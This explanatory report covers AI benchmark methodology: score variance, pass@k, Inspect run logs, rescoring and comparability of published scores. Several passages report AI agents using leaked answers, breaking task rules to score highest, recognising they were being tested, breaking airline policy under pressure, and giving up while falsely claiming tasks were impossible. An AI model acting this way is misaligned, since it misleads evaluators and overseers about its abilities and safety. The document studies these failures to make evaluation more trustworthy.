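An ICC of 1 means that the model always gets the same result on a given sample, while an ICC near 0 means that knowing the sample hardly helps to predict the result.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend publishing the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) alongside accuracy. They ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks with three levels of difficulty, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests searching and combining documents. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA's levels and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. The estimates settled after 8 to 16 attempts per question on GAIA's easier levels and about 32 on the hardest. Timeouts after 120 seconds counted as wrong answers, so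 some of the inconsistency may come from slow services.

A score can have a low ICC without being noisy. The table compares two models with web search on the 26 hardest GAIA questions. The last two rows follow from the published ICC and the variance between questions.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6% | 44.2% |
| ICC | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| w | 0.044 | 0.094 |
| Standard deviation of one run | 4.1 points | 6.0 points |

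GPT-5's ICC is twice GPT-4o's, yet its score varies more from run to run. GPT-4o's ICC is low because it fails almost every question, which leaves little variation between questions. A model can also improve greatly while its ICC falls. On FRAMES, GPT-5 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o with search but had a lower ICC. This counts against the argument by Mustahsan and colleagues that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too. The ICC is less useful than w and the number of samples for judging whether a difference is real.

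### What several attempts can measure

Teams also calculate quite different scores from repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a sample and makes four independent attempts.

| Score | What counts as success | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | each attempt counts separately | 60.0% |
| pass@4 | at least one attempt succeeds | 1 − 0.4⁴ = 97.4% |
| pass^4 | all four attempts succeed | 0.6⁴ = 13.0% |
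| Majority vote | at least three attempts succeed | 47.5% |
| Best of four | the attempt that a selector picks succeeds | 60.0% to 97.4% |

Only the average estimates the same quantity as a single attempt. Pass@k is useful for tasks where one success is enough and someone can recognise it, such as finding a security flaw, while pass^k is useful for a customer-service agent that has to work every time.

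The score from majority voting depends on how ties are handled. The four attempts split two against two 34.6% of the time. Counting ties as wrong gives 47.5%, while breaking them by a coin toss gives 64.8%. Inspect's "majority" option leaves tied samples unscored, so over many such samples the score would be 0.475/0.654, or 72.6%. The option also votes on whether the attempts were correct. Voting on the answers themselves can give a higher score, because two matching correct answers beat two different wrong ones.

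A selector, which may be another model or a set of tests, chooses one attempt without knowing the right answer. Choosing at random gives a score of 60.0%, and always choosing a correct attempt when one exists gives 97.4%. If the selector chooses correctly 80% of the time when some attempts succeed and others fail, the score is 0.130 + 0.8 × 0.845, or 80.5%.

Two teams may therefore have tested the same model even if one publishes 97.4% from four parallel attempts and the other publishes 60.0% from one. A reader cannot convert one score into the other without results for each sample. If the model had a 60% chance of solving each sample on each attempt, pass@4 would be 97.4%, but if it always solved 60% of the samples and never solved the rest, pass@4 would be 60.0%. Bjarnason and colleagues found that five attempts raised Devstral-2's score with nano-agent from 63.5% to 76.2%. DeepSWE-preview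 with R2E-Gym gained more, from 34.4% to 52.9%, although it solved only 15.5% of problems on every attempt.

To estimate these scores from m attempts with c successes, the usual method takes the average over every possible group of k attempts:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a. A team can run ten attempts once and calculate both scores, along with the average, from the same results.

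In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) tested six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. In each run, the agent tried to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the program was scored on a million flights the agent never saw. The score was the chance that the program rated a late flight as more likely to be delayed than a punctual one. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' average scores. When they compared pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Best-of-n selection, which keeps the best of several runs, can be useful with far fewer runs than a ranking needs.

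Keeping the best of three runs still raised the typical score by 0.0081. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka first removed runs that broke the task's data rules, then used a separate set of flights to select the best. Only 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules, but these included the seven highest scores, so selecting by score alone would have favoured them.

### Errors that every run shares

Repetition cannot remove a bias B that every run shares, so the typical error on a fixed benchmark is:

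√(B² + w/(nK))

Suppose a tight token limit lowers a model's score from 60% to 56% on the 500 samples. Running the benchmark eight times instead of once reduces the typical error only from 4.2 points to 4.0, but it narrows the 95% interval for run noise from about ±2.8 points to ±1.0. The team would then report 55% to 57% and exclude the correct value of 60% with more confidence than after one run. A machine with too little memory can have the same effect. Comparing two models does not remove the bias if one needs more tokens or memory than the other.

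Changing the scaffold made a much larger difference in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym over ten runs each. Repeating the runs made these averages more precise but did not remove the gap. Nano-agent allowed 500 tool calls and R2E-Gym 100, which may explain part of the gap, but the scaffolds also differed in their tools and prompts.

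Runs close together in time may also share temporary conditions. Zhou and colleagues sent all five attempts at a problem in the same batch job, so they could not detect whether a provider's service changed over time. Spreading runs over several days, as Anthropic advises, makes some of this error show up as variation between runs. If the run scores then vary much more than w/n predicts, something such as a busy provider probably affected whole runs.

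To find a bias that stays the same every day, a team has to change the suspected cause and rerun the same samples. In the 500-sample example, two runs at the old token limit and two at a higher one would have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point effect.

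## What a run log records and what it lets others check

Repeated runs show how much a score varies, but someone has to read the run log to find out why an attempt failed or whether an attempt scored as successful actually did the task. The run log is the file in which the harness records the settings, attempts and scores.

### The structure of an Inspect log

Inspect writes a log for every benchmark it runs, even if the run fails or the user interrupts it. UK AISI's *Log Files* (November 2026) lists the log's main parts. This table shows them for an invented run of 100 capture-the-flag samples.

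| Part | Invented content | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| `status` | success | whether the run finished |
| `eval` | benchmark "ctf", model "example-2", 12 November 2026, limit of 500,000 tokens | what the team ran, when, and with which limits |
| `plan` | standard agent with a command line, temperature 1.0 | which scaffold and model settings the team used |
| `results` | accuracy 59.8% | the score for the whole run |
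| `stats` | 31 million input tokens, 1 million output tokens | how much model use the run needed |
| `samples` | 100 records | what happened in each attempt |

In this run, 58 attempts were correct, 39 were incorrect and 3 ended in errors. The score is 58/97 because Inspect leaves errors out of the average.

Each attempt has its own record inside `samples`. One of the failures might look like this:

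| Field | Invented content | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| `id`, `epoch` | crypto-07, 1 | which item this was, and in which pass |
| `input`, `target` | the challenge and the correct flag | what the harness asked and which answer it accepted |
| `messages` | instructions, 22 replies, 21 tool outputs | what the model wrote and what its commands returned |
| `events` | model calls, commands and retries, with times | what happened in which order, and how long it took |
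| `scores` | incorrect, no answer submitted | how the scorer marked the attempt |
| `error` | none | whether the infrastructure failed |
| limit usage | 22 turns, 517,000 tokens | whether a limit ended the attempt |

The token count shows that the agent reached its token limit on crypto-07, and the last few messages may show that it had already found the flag and was about to submit it. The score alone makes the task look too hard for the model.

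The `messages` field holds the conversation, while each model call in `events` holds the input for that call. The two differ when the scaffold shortens the conversation, so a reader who wants to know what input the model received at turn 30 needs to check `events`.

Storing the input of every call makes logs large, because each input repeats the earlier conversation. Since version 0.3.206, Inspect has stored repeated messages only once and compressed logs more efficiently, which makes them about ten times smaller on typical agent benchmarks. Some logs still reach several gigabytes, so Inspect can load only the run-level parts or a short summary of each sample.

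### Recomputing, rescoring and running again

The quickest way to check a score is to recompute the average from the stored scores, which takes seconds and needs no model. This can uncover an arithmetic mistake or an undisclosed choice, such as leaving out samples that ended in errors. A reader can also calculate figures the team did not publish, including the run noise, a sample-by-sample comparison with another model, or the score at a smaller budget. But if the scorer marked a correct answer wrong, the recomputed average will contain the same mistake.

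A reader can check the scorer by scoring the stored answers again. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes the `inspect score` command, which does this with the original scorer or a different one. Rescoring is most useful when a model graded the answers, because only the grading has to be repeated. By default, the command keeps the old scores, adds the new ones and saves everything in a separate file (June 2026).

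Suppose one grader accepts 124 of 200 answers and another accepts 116, and they disagree on 14. A person can resolve the disagreements by reading those 14 answers instead of all 200. This will miss answers where both graders make the same mistake, which is a real risk if the graders are similar models.

Rescoring works less well when the scorer tests the state of the sandbox, because Inspect removes it after the attempt. A reader can still look at the test output in the log, but cannot run a corrected test on the agent's work unless the team saved the files.

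Running the benchmark again is the only way to check whether the score is repeatable. It costs as much as the original run, and a different result can be hard to explain. Stored results for each sample make this easier, as Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, found when they reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, Stanford University's harness for language models. They compared the new score for each question with the official one and found several kinds of mismatch:

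- On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched. Random sampling could explain the rest.
- On a reasoning benchmark, the official answers from Pythia, an older open model, were empty and had scored zero. The new run produced real answers with low scores.
- On a benchmark about matching product listings, the two runs had no questions in common. The data-processing software had changed the order of the rows, so HELM had selected different examples.

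From the averages alone, all three would have looked like ordinary differences between runs. Batzner and colleagues could not always identify the cause of a mismatch, because the records often lacked details of how the model was run.

### From a log to a new run

Inspect can turn a log into the settings for a new run. UK AISI's *inspect log* gives the two steps:

1. `inspect log export-config logs/my_run.eval > run.yaml` writes the run's settings to a text file.
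2. `inspect eval --run-config run.yaml` starts a new run with those settings.

The file covers the benchmark, the model, any grader models, the generation settings, the scaffold and the limits. It names the benchmark but does not include its code, so another team also needs the same versions of the benchmark, Inspect and the container image to reproduce the run.

The command `inspect eval-retry` is meant to finish an interrupted run, and it reuses the samples that were already complete. This makes it unsuitable for testing repeatability, because most of the results may be copied from the earlier run. It can also match results to the wrong questions if the samples have no fixed IDs and the team shuffled them. Inspect detects this only if the team used Inspect's own shuffle function.

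A settings file can't restore every condition of the original run. The provider may have retired the model or replaced it without changing its name. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that Together AI began serving a new version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name on the day that version was released. Two runs with identical settings, one before that day and one after, would have tested different models.

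The load on the provider's servers will also be different in a rerun, which affects rounding, waiting times and the number of refused requests. The log records the waits and refusals, so a reader can see whether the first run had unusually long waits or many refusals, but nobody can recreate the same server conditions.

Web pages change, so the correct answer to a task such as finding the cheapest flight or a museum's opening hours may be different now. The log contains the text that the agent's tools returned, so a reader can judge whether the agent's answer was right at the time. Giving that text to a new agent is much harder, because the new agent may visit pages that aren't in the log.

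Many providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, so the log can't include the full reasoning. Readers of the log can still recompute the average, but they will find it harder to tell whether an agent solved a task by understanding it or by recognising a test item.

### Missing calls, crashes and merged logs

As of November 2026, Inspect by default keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that failed. A run with 500 attempts of 40 turns each makes 20,000 calls, so its log lacks nearly all the raw requests and responses. The log still contains the messages for every call, but in Inspect's own format. If a bug in the code that converts them to the provider's format removed an image late in a conversation, the logged messages would still look complete, and only the raw request would show that the image was missing.

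A team with enough storage can keep all the raw calls by using the `--log-model-api` option. For several major providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, Inspect also records the provider's ID for each request, except when requests go out in batches. The team can use this ID to ask the provider about a particular call.

Running more samples at once can leave fewer finished samples on disk after a crash. Suppose 100 samples take equally long, the provider's rate limit fixes the overall speed, and the machine fails halfway through the work. If the harness ran ten samples at a time, about 50 are finished, but if it ran all 100 at once, none are, because each is only half done. UK AISI gives a similar warning about running 100 connections on a dataset of 100 samples.

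The command that recovers completed samples after a crash can leave out the events to save space. Readers can still recompute the average from the resulting log, but they can't see the timing of each call or what the model received.

A large run may use several workers, each writing its own log, called a shard. The average in one shard covers only part of the benchmark, so the team has to merge the shards before publishing a score. The team gives the merge command the same options it gave the workers, and can specify which samples, or how many, the complete run should contain. If one of four workers failed, only 375 of 500 samples might be present, and by default the command would not write a merged log. The team can override this, but the merged log then has the status "started" or "error". This is one reason UK AISI advises readers to check a log's status before analysing it.

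### Edited logs

Teams sometimes have good reasons to change a finished log, for instance because the grader had a bug. Inspect has three tools for this (November 2026):

- Editing a score replaces it with a new value and recalculates the average.
- `inspect log exclude` takes a sample out of the average.
- `inspect log zero` gives a sample the score of an empty attempt. To find that score, the team first runs the sample with an agent that does nothing.

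Running an empty attempt is useful because some scorers could give partial credit to an untouched machine. A zero entered by hand would then be lower than the score an agent gets for doing nothing.

With all three tools, Inspect keeps the earlier score and can record who made the change and why. The exclude and zero commands rewrite the original file, so a team that wants an untouched version has to copy it first. If the team excludes a sample that ended in an error and then retries the run, Inspect runs the sample again and replaces the exclusion with the new result.

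This history helps honest teams keep track of their changes, but it does not prove that nobody tampered with the log. UK AISI points out that whoever wrote a log controls every field in it, including the history. A team could make later tampering detectable by publishing a digest of the file as soon as the run ends. Anyone who receives the log could then calculate its digest and compare it with the published one. This would not detect changes the team made before publishing the digest.

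### Opening a stranger's log

Retrying or rescoring a log runs code that the log names, but reading it, recomputing its average or editing its scores normally does not. A log can name a file with the benchmark's code or a repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and can specify the model service and sandbox to use. A malicious log could therefore run harmful code on the computer of someone who only wanted to check a score. UK AISI advises people to retry and rescore only logs they trust.

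Recomputing can carry the same risk if the benchmark uses its own formula for the average. Inspect does not load an unknown formula from the log's code unless the user adds `--trust-log`. A cautious reader can instead export the individual scores and calculate the average in a spreadsheet. Rescoring or retrying a log from an unknown source is safer with an API key that has a low spending limit, on a separate machine that holds no private files.

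### What researchers found by reading logs

Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 attempts that cost about $40,000 in total. They analysed 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to check transcripts against written rules. One rule was to flag any success that depended on a leaked answer. They started with simple questions and refined them into detailed instructions for the judge, GPT-5.

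Kapoor and colleagues' most serious finding was about the airline tasks in tau-bench. The benchmark's official code included an agent that gave the model worked examples, some of which came from the test itself. They had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent and had to discard all of its scores. They say they would probably have missed the leak if they had looked only at accuracy.

On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents came across the correct answer online in eight cases, either in a copy of the dataset or in a paper. In two of the examples that Kapoor and colleagues describe, the agent ignored the answer and kept working on the task. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) argues that a leaked file does not invalidate a run if the agent never uses it. Searching the logs for leaked answers would therefore overcount cheating unless someone also checked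 what the agent did next.

Benchmarks differ on what counts as cheating. According to *BenchShield* (2026), which draws on more than 31,000 runs, some count an attempt to cheat even if it failed, or if the agent abandoned it and then solved the task honestly, and others do not. To judge an attempt, *BenchShield* requires the task files, the agent's actions, the outcome and the scorer's records, so the conversation alone would not be enough.

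Kapoor and colleagues also found obstacles such as crashed browsers and missing software in 40% to 56% of failed attempts on three benchmarks. The agents might have failed even without these obstacles. On AssistantBench, the rule for detecting obstacles flagged only attempts that ended without a final answer, so almost all of them were bound to be failures. To measure the obstacles' effect, the researchers would have had to save the state of each attempt, fix the fault and continue from there, which they could not afford.

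People checked between 31 and 49 flagged transcripts on each of three benchmarks and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags. They did not measure how many cases the judge had missed, because that would have meant reading many long unflagged transcripts. The true number of shortcuts could therefore be higher.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, went back to the airline tasks with 13 models and a different agent. They looked for tasks that almost no model solved, or on which the stronger models did worse. Language models then read the logs without seeing the official result and judged whether each attempt should have passed, and the researchers checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

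| Fault | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The expected answer contradicted the airline policy given to the agent | 9 |
| Ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer | 8 |
| Errors in the database or the grading | 8 |

Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that models solved only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks this consistently. Removing tasks that nearly every model fails will always raise the average, so confidence in the new figure depends on the evidence that the tasks were faulty. That evidence seems fairly strong, since the researchers checked each task by hand and later learned that another team had found many of the same problems.

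The logs also showed differences between models with similar scores. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same score, but GPT-4 Turbo broke the rules in these tasks roughly four times as often. An airline would care about this difference, although 13 tasks are too few to measure it precisely.

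In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) investigated unexpectedly low scores on capture-the-flag tasks. They used Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that reads Inspect's logs, on a collection of 1,247 transcripts from four models. In some failed attempts, the agent had refused to carry out important steps or had stopped halfway, so the low scores partly reflected unwillingness rather than a lack of skill.

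The team first looked for refusals by searching for phrases such as "not able" and "sorry", but this missed many because models worded them differently. The team then had a language model sort each attempt into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. It chose the right category for 99.0% of 400 attempts that a researcher had labelled. While reviewing these results, the team noticed that some agents had given up and claimed the task was impossible, so it widened the definition of a refusal to include such cases. The 99.0% accuracy was measured under the earlier definition.

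The same paper describes a problem with AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. Error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", so it could tell it was being tested. Researchers discovered this only later. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would make its safety score too good.

Developers have also begun to check their own logs. Poolside, which makes the Laguna models, found that all four agent benchmarks it used could expose solutions through the code's history or web search. According to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the company removed the leaked history, ran an automatic cheating detector on all its runs, reviewed results by hand, and found no significant cheating. This is useful evidence, but Poolside has an interest in the result, so a check of the same logs by outsiders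 would be more convincing.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that this kind of analysis costs little compared with running more attempts, because a judge reads each transcript only a few times, whereas an agent rereads its conversation at every turn. If the conversation grows by 2,000 tokens a turn for 40 turns, the agent reads 1.64 million tokens in total. One reading by the judge takes about 80,000, or 5% as many. Caching narrows the difference in cost. Spending the money on more attempts would only have measured the faulty airline tasks more precisely.

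### Publishing logs or withholding them

Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release logs by default whenever they publish a model or benchmark, with restricted access where necessary. Kapoor and colleagues published all of their logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. The leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have also started to release logs. Outsiders can use released logs to look for faults without paying for new runs.

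The main argument against publishing logs is that they contain the tasks, usually the correct answers and often complete solutions. If a developer trains a model on this text, even by accident, the model's score will rise more than its ability. Agents with web access can also find the answers during a test, as happened on AssistantBench. Publishing the logs of a private benchmark could ruin the test.

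Logs from security or biology tests may contain working attacks or dangerous instructions. Other logs include personal data, a company's confidential prompts or its passwords. Inspect, for example, has a debugging option that adds the values of program variables to error messages, and UK AISI warns that those values can include API keys. Size is a smaller problem now that logs compress well, but storing and sharing thousands of long attempts still costs money.

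Kirgis and colleagues suggest anonymising logs and giving independent evaluators restricted access. Anonymising protects people's data but does not hide test questions or make an attack harmless. Restricted access helps with all three problems, but other readers then have to trust the evaluators, and the developer may choose those evaluators.

A team can also publish a table with one row per attempt and no text from the conversation. Each row would give the sample ID, the epoch, the score, the turns and tokens used, and any limit or error that ended the attempt. Readers could recompute the average, estimate the noise and see how many attempts ran out of tokens, but they could not detect cheating or bad grading. Inspect's sample summaries contain much of this information, but they also include the question and the correct answer, which the team would have to remove for a private benchmark.

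To check for cheating without releasing everything, an outsider could choose some attempts at random and read only those. If 100 randomly chosen attempts contain no cheating, the true rate is probably below 3%, because at a rate of 3% there would be only a 5% chance of finding none:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The outsider has to make the choice, since a developer could leave out the embarrassing cases.

If a benchmark's tasks and solutions are already online, publishing the full logs does little more harm and seems clearly worthwhile. For private or dangerous tests, the best compromise is probably to publish a table of attempts and give an independent evaluator access to the full logs.

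### Shared formats

Each harness has its own log format, so comparing results across harnesses requires converting them first. Every Eval Ever, a project by a group of AI evaluation researchers called the EvalEval Coalition, defines a single format for results and has converters for logs from Inspect, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM. The main file records who ran the test, which model and settings they used, and how to read the score. An optional second file holds the prompts, answers, tool calls and scores for each sample.

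The project also keeps results that disagree. For example, different sources reported MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same LLaMA model because they used different harnesses. Both results are in the collection, where readers can compare the settings. Contributors cannot alter a record after the project accepts it, so they have to file a correction or retraction.

By 4 May 2026, the collection contained more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, according to Batzner and colleagues. Contributors gathered many of the results from existing leaderboards and papers, so these numbers are a poor measure of how many developers have adopted the format. The results came in 31 formats.

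Many of the records are also incomplete. When Batzner and colleagues gave each of the 31 formats equal weight, only 23% of results stated the temperature, 23% the token limit and 27% the provider or platform that ran the model. When they weighted every result equally instead, only 2% identified the platform. Converting old results to a shared format makes these gaps easier to see, but it cannot fill them if nobody recorded the settings during the run.

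## Reporting a score so that others can compare it

Few readers of a benchmark result open its log. They see a score in a table next to other models' scores, and they can tell only from the labels and footnotes whether the scores measure the same thing. Two pairs of scores from 2026 show how far apart such scores can be.

### 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation behind the benchmark, gave two scores for the model on the same day in September 2026. On the same games, the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

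The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained in July why this matters. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

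ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
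| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The headline scores also come from different effort levels, "max" and "high". With both at "max", the gap is 35.9 points. Effort level changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but only about 3 with the Provider Adapter, so a finding about effort from one harness does not apply to the other.

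The comparison that spread in the press was more misleading than either number alone, because Astra and Sol had run with different harness settings. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, with a footnote explaining that Astra had run with OpenAI's own harness settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admitted that TNW's launch coverage had left this out. With the Standard harness for both models, Astra's lead over Sol is still very large, but it shrinks from 92.1 points to 54.9.

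ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. The benchmark's score instead compares a player's performance, measured in actions, with a human baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A score of 62.7% therefore can't be compared directly with the 100% figure, which is the share of games that humans can solve.

### 72.6% and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0

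OSWorld 2.0 tests whether agents can do long office and professional tasks on a computer, such as filing an expense claim from receipts and emails. The median of its 108 tasks takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), the paper that introduced it in June, reports a best result of 20.6%, from Claude Opus 4.8. In September, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

The main difference is the scoring rule. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The 20.6% counts only tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint, while the 72.6% gives partial credit for tasks it did not finish. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, its partial score would be 95%, but it would complete only a quarter of the tasks:

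0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25

Real checkpoints differ in weight and are not independent, but partial scores can still be far higher than completion rates. In the runs where Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks, its partial score was 54.8%. The partial score is the one to compare with Astra's 72.6%, and it reduces Astra's apparent lead from 52 points to about 18.

Even those two numbers are not fully comparable, because OpenAI used an August version of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access. Within OpenAI's table, the closest comparison is with Claude Opus 5, which scored 70.2% on the same version and subset. OpenAI says the benchmark's authors reproduced the Claude results under the official settings. It also says Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading, so a score from there would reflect yet another setup.

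OpenAI labeled its row "offline set, partial score", which makes the comparison possible, but someone copying the number can easily leave the label out. A reader who then looks up the benchmark in Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* finds a chart of full completions, where the scores are much lower.

The number of tasks behind a score can also be unclear. On 108 tasks, 22 completions would give 20.4% and 23 would give 21.3%, so a score of 20.6% cannot come from one pass over all of them. It could be an average over several passes, or 22 out of 107.

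### Large effects and small ones

Some undisclosed settings matter less than this. This table compares the two pairs with other cases in which evaluators changed one part of a test or scored the same runs in two ways.

| What changed | Model and benchmark | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| API provider | GLM-4.6, GPQA Diamond | from below 40% to about 80% |
| Memory between requests | GPT-6 Astra at "max", ARC-AGI-3 | from 62.7% to 98.6% |
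| Partial credit | Claude Opus 4.8, OSWorld 2.0 | from 20.6% to 54.8% |
| Scaffold | Kimi K2 Thinking, SWE-bench Verified | up to 15 points |
| Scaffold | GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | up to 11 points |
| Container resources | a Claude model, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points |
| Prompt and temperature | gpt-oss, GPQA Diamond | from 74% to 80%, not significant |

The scaffold figures come from Epoch AI, which gives them as percentages. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* treats them as percentage points and describes a chart in which the two models' scores range from about 55% to 72% across three scaffolds. Leading models' scores often differ by less than that, so if a table compares coding agents without naming their scaffolds, its ranking may reflect the scaffolds as much as the models.

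The prompt and container-resource results are both 6 points, but Anthropic's resource effect was statistically significant, while the spread between prompts on GPQA Diamond was no larger than ordinary variation between runs. Evaluators usually average 8 to 32 runs of this benchmark, which reduces such noise. A prompt effect of a point or two could still exist, but finding it would take many more attempts.

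The result also applies only to a modern reasoning model answering single questions. Epoch AI notes that prompts mattered more for older models and can matter a great deal for agents, where the prompt is part of the scaffold. If a benchmark uses a second model, for instance to grade the answers or play the customer in a customer-service test, the choice of that model can also have a sizable effect.

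Epoch AI says the scaffold has the "single biggest impact on the overall performance" but, later in the same article, calls the provider the biggest source of variation. The two claims are consistent if the first concerns how an evaluator sets up an agent test and the second concerns how the evaluator accesses the model, especially an open one. The provider test counted failed requests as wrong answers, so GLM-4.6's lowest scores in the table are weak evidence of how well the model reasons.

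### What OpenAI and ARC Prize publish

OpenAI's announcement of Astra reports dozens of benchmarks on one page, while ARC Prize has a written testing policy for a single family of benchmarks. The next table compares what each gives the reader. The first column covers only the announcement, not the system card OpenAI published with it.

| Information | OpenAI's announcement | ARC Prize on ARC-AGI-3 |
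|---|---|---|
| Harness or scaffold | in footnotes, for a few benchmarks | a label on each result, with public code |
| Limits | in footnotes, for two security benchmarks | token limits in a public file; $10,000 per run |
| Number of attempts | for one security benchmark | one run, without averaging |
| Reasoning effort | the highest score at any effort | a separate score for each level |
| Errors and refusals | some refusals, in footnotes; nothing on infrastructure errors | a reason for each effort level left out; no rule for single failed games |
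| Machine resources | none | none |
| Logs | none | replays of games |

Machine resources hardly matter for ARC Prize's two harnesses, because the model plays the games without running its own code, but they do matter for Terminal-Bench 4.0. OpenAI reports Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores of 57.9% for Astra and 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, but doesn't say in the announcement whether the two models had the same memory, scaffold or number of attempts.

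One of OpenAI's footnotes also changes how two models compare. On a test of recent software vulnerabilities, the table lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 5.5% and Astra at 39.0%. In the footnote, OpenAI calls the 5.5% an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit and adds that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Using that score, Astra's result is about three times Sol's rather than seven times.

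Refusals are handled in several ways within the same table. On one health benchmark, another Claude model answered when Fable 5.1 refused. OpenAI left the Fable models out of three science benchmarks because they refused most of the questions. On two other benchmarks, the scores in the Fable 5 column come from Mythos, a version of the model with fewer safeguards. Each choice has a reason, but the column does not report the scores of a single system that a customer could buy.

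Reporting the highest score at any effort makes results look slightly too good. Suppose six effort levels are equally good and each gets one run, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, as on the 500-sample benchmark earlier. The highest of six independent results is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the true score:

1.27 × 1.4 ≈ 1.8 points

A competitor that ran only one level would not get this advantage. The problem is smaller when one level is clearly the best, because chance then has little effect on which level scores highest. A team can avoid the problem by choosing a level and then rerunning the benchmark at that level to get the score it publishes.

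ARC Prize's practice is more open but also has weaknesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scored lower at "low" effort (17.5%) than at "none" (35.2%). This could be a real quirk of the model or an unlucky run, and one run per level is not enough to tell which. The policy also says that no semi-private run may cost more than $10,000, yet all twelve Astra runs cost more than $17,000, so readers can't learn from the policy what limit, if any, the harness enforced.

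*Intelligence Benchmarking*, from a second independent evaluator, Artificial Analysis, includes general testing parameters, prompt templates, answer extraction rules and grader model prompts. Another team can reuse these directly, which is harder to do with a description in words.

### Guidance and a minimum list

Existing guidance covers different parts of the problem because it addresses different people. Inspect Evals writes for those who build benchmarks. It tells them to:

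- fix each dataset to an exact version, so that a later change upstream does not change the test
- give samples permanent IDs and set the seed for any shuffling
- say what a "turn" counts, and make the limit count the same thing
- record why each attempt ended
- let unexpected errors stop the run instead of hiding them
- compare a grader model with 50 to 100 labels from people or a stronger grader before trusting it to rank systems.

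These steps make it possible to report a score well, but they don't cover what to report alongside it. Inspect Evals is also meant to let users replace the dataset, scaffold, scorer and grader of any benchmark. This is useful for research, but readers can then tell less about what a team ran from the benchmark's name alone.

Anthropic wants benchmarks to publish the two resource figures for each task and how the container software enforces them. It also wants developers to document resources as carefully as prompts or temperature. OpenAI advises teams running its models to use its newer API format, retain the reasoning and turn on compaction. None of the three asks teams to state how many configurations they tried before choosing one to publish.

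Putting this guidance together with the cases above gives a minimum list.

| What to publish | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Model version, provider, API format and reasoning effort | blaming the model for a faulty provider or a low effort setting |
| Benchmark version, task set and number of tasks | comparing all of OSWorld 2.0 with its offline subset |
| Scoring rule, number of submissions allowed and any grader model | reading 72.6% partial credit as 72.6% of tasks completed |
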